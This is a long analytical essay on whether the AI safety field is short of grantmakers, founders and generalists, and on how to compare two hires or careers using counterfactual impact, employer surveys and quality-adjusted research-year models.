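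The strongest claim comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), by Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

But a delay does less harm than losing the money. Suppose a dollar spent on AI safety becomes a fifth less useful each year, because less time is left to influence how AI develops. Delaying $30 million by one year then does as much harm as losing $6 million. If the backlog grows and the delay reaches five years, the equivalent loss rises to about $20 million. A grantmaker's value therefore depends on how long the backlog is as well as how much money they move.

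The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes assesses grants for SFF, doubted that funders had to delay giving money at all. Alexander said five organisations, including METR and MATS, could each use another $10 million. SFF hires people for a month or two to investigate applicants, and they direct millions of dollars. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

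Muehlhauser gave four reasons why good organisations might still lack money. They might want other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. More money might help them do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Their needs might have grown since their last grant, or their renewal might be waiting for someone to review it. Only the last two reasons suggest a shortage of grantmakers. When organisations don't meet the standard, the funder thinks it can find better uses for the money. That is a reason to look for better uses, but it doesn't show that anyone will find them.

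Another commenter compared about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers with about 50 grantmakers. Each grantmaker would have 28 workers to cover, or about three average-sized organisations, and many of those workers have jobs at companies or in government and need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the worker count was probably too low, and that the relevant number is how many people could work on AI safety if someone funded them. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because that number could include almost anyone.

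Hiring for the posts also gave mixed evidence. Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because too few people had applied, but later wrote in a rejection email that it had received over 1,500 applications. Muehlhauser said the organisation often ends a round with too few people who meet its standard, and won't hire below it, partly because managers' time is scarce. A reader replied that it should hire more managers. If managers' time does limit hiring, part of the shortage of grantmakers is a shortage of people to supervise them, much like the shortage of senior researchers.

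Funders can also change how they make grants. Manifund, which lets selected people make grants independently, made 234 grants in 2025 and has one full-time employee working on AI safety. Coefficient Giving published 226. Manifund's grants averaged about $26,000 and Coefficient Giving's about $1.8 million, and the two moved similar amounts of money per employee. But Manifund leaves much of the judgement to people outside its staff, and nobody has compared the results.

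Others are trying to reduce the work of assessing projects. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database that would let donors share information about projects, along with a $1 million round of small grants to test it. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, uses SFF's method of choosing grants but aims to be quicker, and planned to announce its first decisions two months after applications closed. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* says Coefficient Giving's evaluations regularly take months. If such methods work, the field could spend more without hiring many more grantmakers.

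### Finding people to fund

The case for hiring grantmakers increasingly depends on active grantmaking, in which funders identify a gap, design a project to fill it and look for a founder. In passive grantmaking, they assess the applications they receive. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving has moved towards active grantmaking, which takes far more staff time per dollar, because it hasn't received good applications for many important projects. One example is a credible scorecard of AI companies' safety practices.

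In September 2026, Coefficient Giving published *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A funder with plenty of money that advertises for people to spend it probably lacks founders. But the call doesn't show whether capable founders are rare or whether many of them would rather not work on the funder's ideas.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked when a funder would *not* say it needed more grantmakers. If money is plentiful but strong applicants are scarce, grantmakers who only read applications have little to do and might achieve more by running projects themselves. In that case, hiring more grantmakers makes sense only if active grantmaking works. Muehlhauser reports strong success with it but gives no figures. Someone who had worked at an incubator thought that founding one organisation is usually more effective than persuading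 others to found a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on and most talented people are already busy.

If Muehlhauser is right, one good grantmaker can relieve two shortages at once. But the people Coefficient Giving wants to hire would do more good as founders if the commenters are right, and hiring them would worsen the shortage of founders.

### When more money makes generalists more valuable

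More money raises the value of people who can spend it well, because good projects require both. Suppose 50 grantmakers can each place $20 million a year in good projects. If donors offer only $500 million a year, a 51st grantmaker could improve the choice of projects but couldn't increase the amount of work funded. If donors offer $1.8 billion, the same person adds $20 million of work a year. Likewise, a founder or programme manager adds more when their project doesn't have to compete with equally good ones for a fixed budget.

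The prediction fails if the money doesn't come. Anthropic's share price could fall, staff might prefer to fund animal welfare or global health, and donors might leave the money in charitable accounts for years. The field would then have trained people for posts that nobody can pay for. The field also relied on a windfall in 2022, and few of the fieldbuilding projects started then survived. Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer of effective altruism, lost his fortune later that year when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

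It also partly fails if most of the money goes to large organisations that already exist. Funders could spend an extra $1 billion on 28 grants the size of Redwood's. A few grantmakers could handle those, especially if most were renewals, and the field would need no new founders. The organisations would need more managers and recruiters, but they could divide the work into specialised jobs, which outsiders can fill more easily. The people described in the April paper, who understand the field and can make strategic decisions alone, would gain less.

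Reid explains that global health organisations need time to make bigger plans, hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums. Coefficient Giving is giving more now partly to prepare its grantees for later donors. The same reasoning supports hiring some AI safety generalists before the Anthropic money arrives, provided the organisations could still pay them if it didn't arrive.

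### Good ideas that nobody adopts

Topaz et al. say that the field lacks the coordination and political will to carry out all its good technical and policy ideas. This supports their view that more research would add little, but it could also undermine the case for generalists. If twenty good policy proposals are ready and legislators will take up only four a year, a programme manager who helps researchers write five more achieves almost nothing.

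Only some generalists can increase political will. A communications director might change what voters think about AI, and an organiser might build a coalition that persuades a legislator to sponsor a bill. An operations manager could help by freeing up their time, but the same manager at a research institute would mostly help produce more proposals that go unused. If political will is the limit, then advocates and the people who support them would add more than recruiters for research fellowships.

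One critic of the field's funders argues that AI safety has very few political activists, so nobody turns good proposals into draft laws or campaigns for them. The critic suggests that funders overlook this because their AI safety teams have about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. But a grantmaker who works on AI governance has argued that advocacy experience is less useful than people think, because feedback in politics is slow and weak, and advocates often disagree about which of their efforts worked. If that is true, hiring more advocates might not create much political will, and it would take years to find out.

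Sometimes people want to do the work but lack the skills. Government bodies in the US, Britain and the EU are responsible for testing advanced AI models, but Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, says they are small and can't yet test for all the right risks or compare results between companies. It made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to help fill these gaps. The government bodies rely on outside experts, so more technical researchers could help them immediately.

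Companies can also adopt a safety method without waiting for a new law. Cost or doubts about whether the method works may stop them, and better research could remove either obstacle. So a surplus of policy proposals doesn't mean the field has enough technical results.

Political will can also change suddenly. A serious accident could make governments willing to act within weeks. They would then need proposals that people had already worked out in detail, so even a large stock of proposals that has gone unused for years has some value. The field would also need people who could act quickly and already had contacts in government, because those relationships take more than a few weeks to build.

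### Missing systems

One employer the two career-changers interviewed thought that organisations lacked systems as well as people, and that they often had no records of past decisions, no proper handover when someone left, and no good way to measure their progress. Other interviewees described similar problems less directly.

Without such systems, a new hire may add much less than expected. Suppose a programme manager spends three months working out how to run a fellowship and leaves after a year without writing anything down. The next manager must spend three months learning the same things. If the first manager had spent two weeks writing instructions that cut this to one month, each successor would save two months.

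Building these systems is generalist work, so organisations that lack them still need generalists. But the need for such systems is a reason to hire one experienced operations manager before several junior ones. There is little evidence, and the problem may only affect organisations that grew quickly from a few founders.

### What funders won't pay for

A project can also fail because the people with money won't support it. Coefficient Giving provided about three-quarters of the 2025 total for the seven funders in the table, so a project it wouldn't fund had few other options. Muehlhauser also says that money from other funders is scarcer. Hazell says a donor's preferences or other constraints sometimes prevent grantmakers from funding work they think is good, though this wasn't a major problem in Hazell's own job.

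This should ease as other funders grow. On the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the total would fall to a little over half in 2026. But funders want different things, so money from one doesn't always replace money from another. SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, prioritizes efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. SFF expected to give slightly less in 2026 than in 2025, so growth elsewhere may not reach groups working on those restrictions.

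American tax law adds another restriction. Ordinary charities, or 501(c)(3) organisations, can do only limited lobbying. 501(c)(4) groups can lobby much more, but gifts to them aren't tax-deductible. An Anthropic employee has argued that charities doing AI safety research now have plenty of money, while lobbying groups are still very short of it.

The Anthropic windfall may not do much to change this. Some staff will probably put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that offer an immediate tax deduction and usually give only to charities. Research organisations could then have more money than they can use while lobbying groups still can't afford staff. One more generalist might add a lot at the research organisations, but a lobbying group that already has good candidates would gain more from an unrestricted donation than from another candidate.

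## How to compare two hires or two careers

How much a job matters is a poor guide to whether a particular person should take it, because someone else might do it almost as well. A better measure is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if the person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. It has four parts:

gain = (value of the post with this person) − (its value with whoever would otherwise hold it) + (what that other person then does elsewhere) − (what this person would otherwise have done)

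Someone choosing between two jobs can leave out what they would do if they took neither, because it is the same in both cases.

Suppose one person has offers for a research post and a generalist post. The research post yields 100 units of value a year with this person and 95 with the runner-up, so taking it adds 5 a year. The generalist post yields 60 a year, but if this person declines, it will stand empty for six months until the employer finds someone equally good, so taking it adds 30 in the first year. So far, the generalist post is the better choice, although the research post yields much more value.

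The order reverses if the runner-up for the research post would do useful work elsewhere. If that work is worth 40 a year, taking the research post adds 45.

But the person who would have filled the generalist post after six months may do other work instead. If that work is also worth 40 a year, it adds 20 in the second half of the first year, which brings the generalist post's total for that year to 50 and puts it ahead again. From the second year on, taking the post adds only the 40 a year that this person contributes elsewhere, because someone equally good would have held the post anyway.

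| Period and assumption | Gain from taking the research post | Gain from taking the generalist post |
|---|---|---|
| First year, no useful work for anyone displaced | 5 | 30 |
| First year, other work only for the research runner-up | 45 | 30 |
| First year, other work for both displaced people | 45 | 50 |
| Two years, other work for both | 90 | 90 |
| Three years, other work for both | 135 | 130 |

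The vacancy lasted six months in every row, so its length can't settle the choice by itself.

An exceptional researcher should usually stay in research. If they would produce 300 units a year and the runner-up 100, their taking the research post adds 200 a year, not counting what the runner-up does elsewhere. Taking the generalist post instead would add at most 60 a year, even if it would otherwise stay empty permanently.

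### Where the displaced person goes

One of 80,000 Hours' main early ideas was that other people can often replace you. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to save 100 lives, but if they had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes oversimplifying this, and worried that the argument had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

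They gave three reasons why a person's real impact may not be far below their apparent impact. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is the top candidate and may be much better than the next. And the person who would otherwise have got the job can do useful work elsewhere. They suggested asking the employer what it would do if you said no. This is good advice, though an employer who wants to hire you has an obvious reason to say it would struggle.

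The displaced person's work is the hardest part to estimate, because that person may displace someone else. If the runner-up takes another research job and produces 40 units there, and the next candidate would have produced 38, the field gains only 2 at that step. The total can still be large if someone further down the chain fills a post that would have stayed empty. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* argues that this can happen even when several people want the original job. The runner-up for a research post might even become the programme manager that another organisation couldn't find.

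The chain can also lead out of AI safety. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that people further along the chain are less likely to care about the same causes as the first person, and that the jobs they take may matter less. If a rejected safety researcher goes to work on making AI more capable, the third part of the formula could be negative.

A shortage affects this part of the formula as well as how long vacancies last. If many organisations are looking for good programme managers, the runner-up for one job will probably soon get another. So someone who joins a scarce group fills one more vacancy overall, even if the job they take had another good applicant. In a crowded group, one more person leaves someone else without a job. MATS found more promising junior researchers than the field could supervise, so a junior who loses a research job to a slightly better candidate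 may not find another. The gain from the better candidate taking the job would then be close to the 5 units in the first row of the table.

### How far ahead the best candidate is

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) drew imaginary applicants at random to test the common assumption that a job with hundreds of applicants must have a runner-up nearly as good as the winner. When ability followed a bell curve, like height, the gap between the best two candidates shrank as more people applied and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the top candidate was only a modest setback.

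The result reversed when ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, as with income. A larger pool of applicants had more people who might come close to the best, but the best was also more likely to be exceptional. With the spread that 80,000 Hours chose, the second effect was larger, so the gap grew, but with a smaller spread it stayed the same. We therefore can't tell from the number of applicants how replaceable the winner is unless we also know how much ability varies in that job, and nobody has measured this for generalists in AI safety.

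The number of posts being filled also matters. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. MATS takes around 100 fellows at a time, so the last fellow it accepts is probably very little better than the first person it rejects. An organisation hires only one chief of staff, which favours a generalist post over a place on a large research fellowship. But a small nonprofit's only research lead is just as hard to replace as its chief of staff.

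The real gaps are probably smaller than the simulated ones, for two reasons. Employers can't measure ability accurately, so the person they rank first may not be the best, and the gaps shrank when 80,000 Hours added such errors to its model. Applicants also tend to resemble one another, because people who would be terrible at the job don't apply and overqualified people look for something more senior.

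Some runners-up are not worth hiring once the employer counts the management time they need. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) describes an employer choosing between candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, each of whom would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Net of that cost, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate is only 36% more productive than the second but adds five times as much. If only the third were available, the employer might as well leave the post empty. The same could be true of a programme manager who needs so much guidance that the founder saves no time.

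The 2026 guide to fieldbuilding from 80,000 Hours reports that the best candidate for an AI safety job is often significantly better than the second best, and that the few people who meet employers' standards tend to get several offers. But having several offers also makes the choice between them matter less. Suppose someone has offers for two generalist posts, worth 60 and 55 units of value a year, and both would otherwise stay empty. Working in AI safety at all adds up to 60 units a year, but choosing the better post over the other adds only 5. Each employer could still truthfully report that it would lose the full value of its post without this candidate.

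### When an employer's best choice is not the field's

The last part of the formula, what the person would otherwise have done, matters a lot when an employer chooses between two people. Suppose a nonprofit needs a programme manager. One candidate is a safety researcher who would produce 60 units a year in the job. She now produces 50 a year in a research post that nobody else would fill. The other candidate comes from outside the field, would produce 40 a year in the job, and would otherwise contribute nothing to AI safety.

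The nonprofit gains 20 more units by hiring the researcher than by hiring the outsider, but the field gains only 10 units from hiring the researcher, compared with 40 from hiring the outsider. Even an outsider who produced 15 units would be the better choice for the field.

Employers have little reason to consider what a hire's previous organisation loses, because they don't bear that loss. The loss strengthens the case for hiring outsiders into posts they can do reasonably well. It also means that an organisation that fills its vacancies from neighbouring organisations may look very successful while adding almost nothing. A funder of several organisations is better placed than any one of them to notice this.

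### Comparative advantage

People have a comparative advantage in the job where they give up the least by doing it, compared with others who could do it. This need not be the job they are best at. Suppose an organisation needs one researcher and one programme manager, and has two people:

| Person | Value as researcher | Value as programme manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 |

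Ana is better than Ben at both research and management, and research is her stronger skill. Together they produce 120 units if Ana does the research and Ben manages, but 140 if they swap. Ana has the comparative advantage in management because she gives up 1.25 units of research for each unit of management, while Ben gives up 3.

The four-part formula gives the same answer. If Ana becomes the programme manager, the post is worth 80 instead of 20, Ben adds 60 in research, and Ana gives up the 100 she would have added there. The gain is 80 − 20 + 60 − 100 = 20.

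Now suppose Ana's colleague is Carl, who would produce 90 units in research and 75 in management. Together they produce 175 units with Ana in research and Carl in management, and 170 the other way round, so Ana should now do the research. The right job for Ana has changed because Carl is a better manager than Ben, even though her own abilities are the same and the organisation still needs a programme manager.

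This is why a shortage of generalists across the field is a reason for a particular researcher to consider switching, but not enough to decide it. The decision also depends on how good they would be at the other job, who would replace them, and who else might take the generalist post. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group, offers a simpler rule in the 2026 guide: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." That would be good advice for Ana if Ben were her colleague, but bad advice if Carl were.

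80,000 Hours made a similar point in October 2018, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*. It said that an organisation's high opinion of its last hire doesn't mean that most readers should plan their careers around working there. The organisation may value that person so highly because very few people could do the same job. One commenter feared that such messages would lead a young management consultant to give up a promising career and end up applying for jobs year after year. The same could happen to researchers who hear that the field needs generalists, resign, and then find that employers want generalists with ten years' experience.

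### Asking employers what a hire is worth

The most direct attempts to measure a hire's value are surveys of people who run effective altruism organisations. For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to them or anyone else for three years. It asked leaders nearly the same question for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). For the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, Rethink Priorities asked narrower questions of 25 people at a meeting for leaders in the movement.

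| Year | What the money would make up for | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Losing a recent hire for three years (median) | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 2018 | Losing a recent hire for three years (median) | $450,000 | $3 million |
| 2024 | Hiring the second choice instead of the first (mean) | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024 | Leaving the post empty (mean) | $272,222 | $1.45 million |

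The early figures aren't absurd, even though they are far higher than the salaries. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the charity evaluator GiveWell had about 25 staff and directed about $100 million a year to charities. Someone who improved its recommendations by a few per cent could plausibly be worth millions over three years.

But the 2017 and 2018 question doesn't match the formula. Leaders had to imagine that the hire couldn't work for anyone, so their answers include the loss of any work the person might have done elsewhere. They also had to value keeping someone, which is usually worth more than hiring someone new. Someone with a job offer is in between, since the employer has done the search but not the training. When commenters pointed out the mismatch, the 80,000 Hours staff member who wrote the question conceded that its framing was probably a mistake.

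In its 2019 review of the figures, 80,000 Hours added that leaders' estimates might be wrong. Most had answered within a couple of minutes, and it is easier to picture losing a colleague than how the team would adapt. An organisation that raises money easily will also ask for an enormous sum in compensation for losing someone, because extra money is of little use to it. A high answer can therefore reflect either the value of staff or the low value of extra donations. 80,000 Hours advised people not to rely on the numbers when choosing a career.

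The spread of the answers supports that advice. In 2018, a tenth of respondents put a senior hire at $380,000 or less, and another tenth at $20 million or more. The median tripled in a year while the average fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million, and the value of senior staff probably didn't change that much.

None of the surveys compares researchers with generalists. In 2018, 80,000 Hours published one figure for senior hires, such as directors of research and directors of operations, and one for junior hires, such as research assistants and events organisers. It also asked what Coefficient Giving should pay to add certain specialists to the community. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million for a technical AI safety researcher and $1.43 million for an AI strategy researcher, but the question didn't cover operations managers or fieldbuilders.

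The 2024 questions are much closer to the formula, because they separate a post that the runner-up would fill from one that would stay empty. At both levels of seniority, getting the first choice instead of the second was worth a little under a third as much as filling the post at all. Suppose a research post and a generalist post are equally valuable, the research post would otherwise go to a typical runner-up, and nobody displaced does anything useful elsewhere. On these figures, the generalist post is the better choice if it would otherwise stay empty for more than about a third of the person's time in it, or about a year for someone who would stay three years.

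This calculation relies on survey answers that typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on each question, and some respondents found the questions hard to understand. Most respondents worked at organisations that build the effective altruism community, so their runners-up may not resemble those at a technical AI safety nonprofit.

People who hire also disagree about the gap between the best candidate and the next. A recruiter with more than six years' experience at one effective altruism organisation couldn't remember two top candidates who were indistinguishable, and thought the best might sometimes have twice the impact of the next. A sceptic replied that, taken literally, the survey implied employers would be as happy with their first choice working about two-thirds of full-time hours for a full salary as with their second choice working full-time. The sceptic found this hard to believe,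 especially for junior posts.

Respondents in 2024 also thought most of a hire's value would come after their first job, typically putting the person's lifetime value to the community at about five times the value of filling the post. What each job leads to therefore matters a lot when comparing careers. 80,000 Hours' fieldbuilding guide reports that people generally find it easier to move from research or policy into fieldbuilding than the other way round. That is a reason for someone who is unsure to start in research, even if a generalist post would add more this year. The reason is weaker for people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, because they would have less time to benefit from switching later.

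### Counting research years

Another approach is to model how a programme changes its participants' careers. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published models of several training programmes and events. The models used a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them).

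The Center calculates quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) by multiplying each participant's research time by weights for job type, ability, productivity and topic. It counts a professor as ten research scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of a research scientist. It also reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, and allows for the chance that the person leaves AI. The benefit of a programme is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it.

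| Programme | Cost | Additional QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
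| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

For comparison, the Center estimated that paying a talented scientist for one year would cost $500,000 and produce 84 QARYs. It assumed that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as robustness, then made some reductions for time and productivity. In the models, a social event costing about as much as a used car was worth nearly two years of this scientist's work.

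That result depends heavily on how much the event changed what its guests went on to study. The Center relied on the impressions of people who ran such programmes, and one reader complained of not knowing where their numbers came from or why they believed them. The Center called the analysis a starting point for discussion. It also showed how much depends on the value of research now compared with research later. With its 20% discount, one research year now is worth about six in eight years' time. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay, a research year now is worth only 0.23 of one in eight years' time.

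The choice of unit also settles much of the comparison between researchers and generalists in advance. Consider three people who might join or support a ten-person research team:

- An operations manager who frees 60 hours of researchers' time a week, as in the earlier example, adds 1.5 QARYs a year if the researchers are average scientists working on robustness.
- An eleventh researcher who spends 32 hours a week on research adds 0.8.
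- A communications director who persuades a government to test AI models before release adds nothing, unless the new rule leads to more research.

The Center acknowledges that any work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders is "implicitly not valued" in the QARY framework. Some generalists still do well under it. The operations manager scores higher than the eleventh researcher, and several fieldbuilding programmes look excellent. But generalists' work counts only for the research it makes possible, so if the field mainly lacks political will, the people who could supply it get no credit for doing so.

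QARYs can also hide a bottleneck within research, because the weights don't depend on how many other researchers or generalists the field has. In the earlier example, the field had 400 researchers and too few generalists to run their projects. One more average researcher would have nothing to do, but a model that assumed a normal year of work would still count a full QARY. It would show no diminishing returns however many researchers joined.

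The Center suggests two remedies. One is to estimate how research affects later outcomes, such as the risk of a catastrophe, and compare every kind of work by those outcomes. The other is to set a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. Either would make it possible to credit the work of lobbyists and communications directors. But setting an exchange rate requires deciding how many years of research a year of lobbying is worth, which is what people already disagree about.

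### Following what happens to posts

Surveys and models both depend on people guessing what would have happened otherwise. Records of what happens when organisations fill a post or fail to fill it would be more convincing, but nobody seems to have published any for AI safety.

Comparing organisations before and after they hire a generalist would mislead, because organisations often hire just after receiving a grant. Suppose ten organisations each hire a programme manager and go from four projects a year to six, while ten similar ones try to hire one, fail, and go from four to five. The first ten would probably have added one project each anyway, so each programme manager added about one more. Even that estimate could be too high, since well-run organisations may find it easier both to hire and to start projects.

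The fairest comparison would be between an organisation whose first choice accepted and one whose first choice, a similar candidate, declined at the last minute for a chance reason, such as a partner who couldn't move. What the second organisation did next is a good guide to what the first would have done without its hire. It may have hired the runner-up, left the post empty or given the work to a researcher, and applying the formula requires knowing which.

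Anyone studying this question would also need to follow the runners-up. Taking a contested research job does more good than it seems to if most of those who narrowly miss such jobs are doing other useful safety work a year later, and less if most have left the field. The same records for generalists would show whether employers are competing for a small group of people. Coefficient Giving could collect much of this data by asking its grantees to report when they advertised each post, when they filled it and what they did in the meantime. Talent Commons, the shared database of applicants from the Generator Residency, might help to trace runners-up who agreed to it.

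Few cases would be available at first, because a typical AI safety organisation hires only a handful of people a year. A year or two of records from 50 organisations might show whether generalist posts stay empty longer than research posts, and where the runners-up go. The harm from leaving a post empty would take longer to measure, since the effects of a badly chosen research project or a poorly run fellowship can take years to appear.
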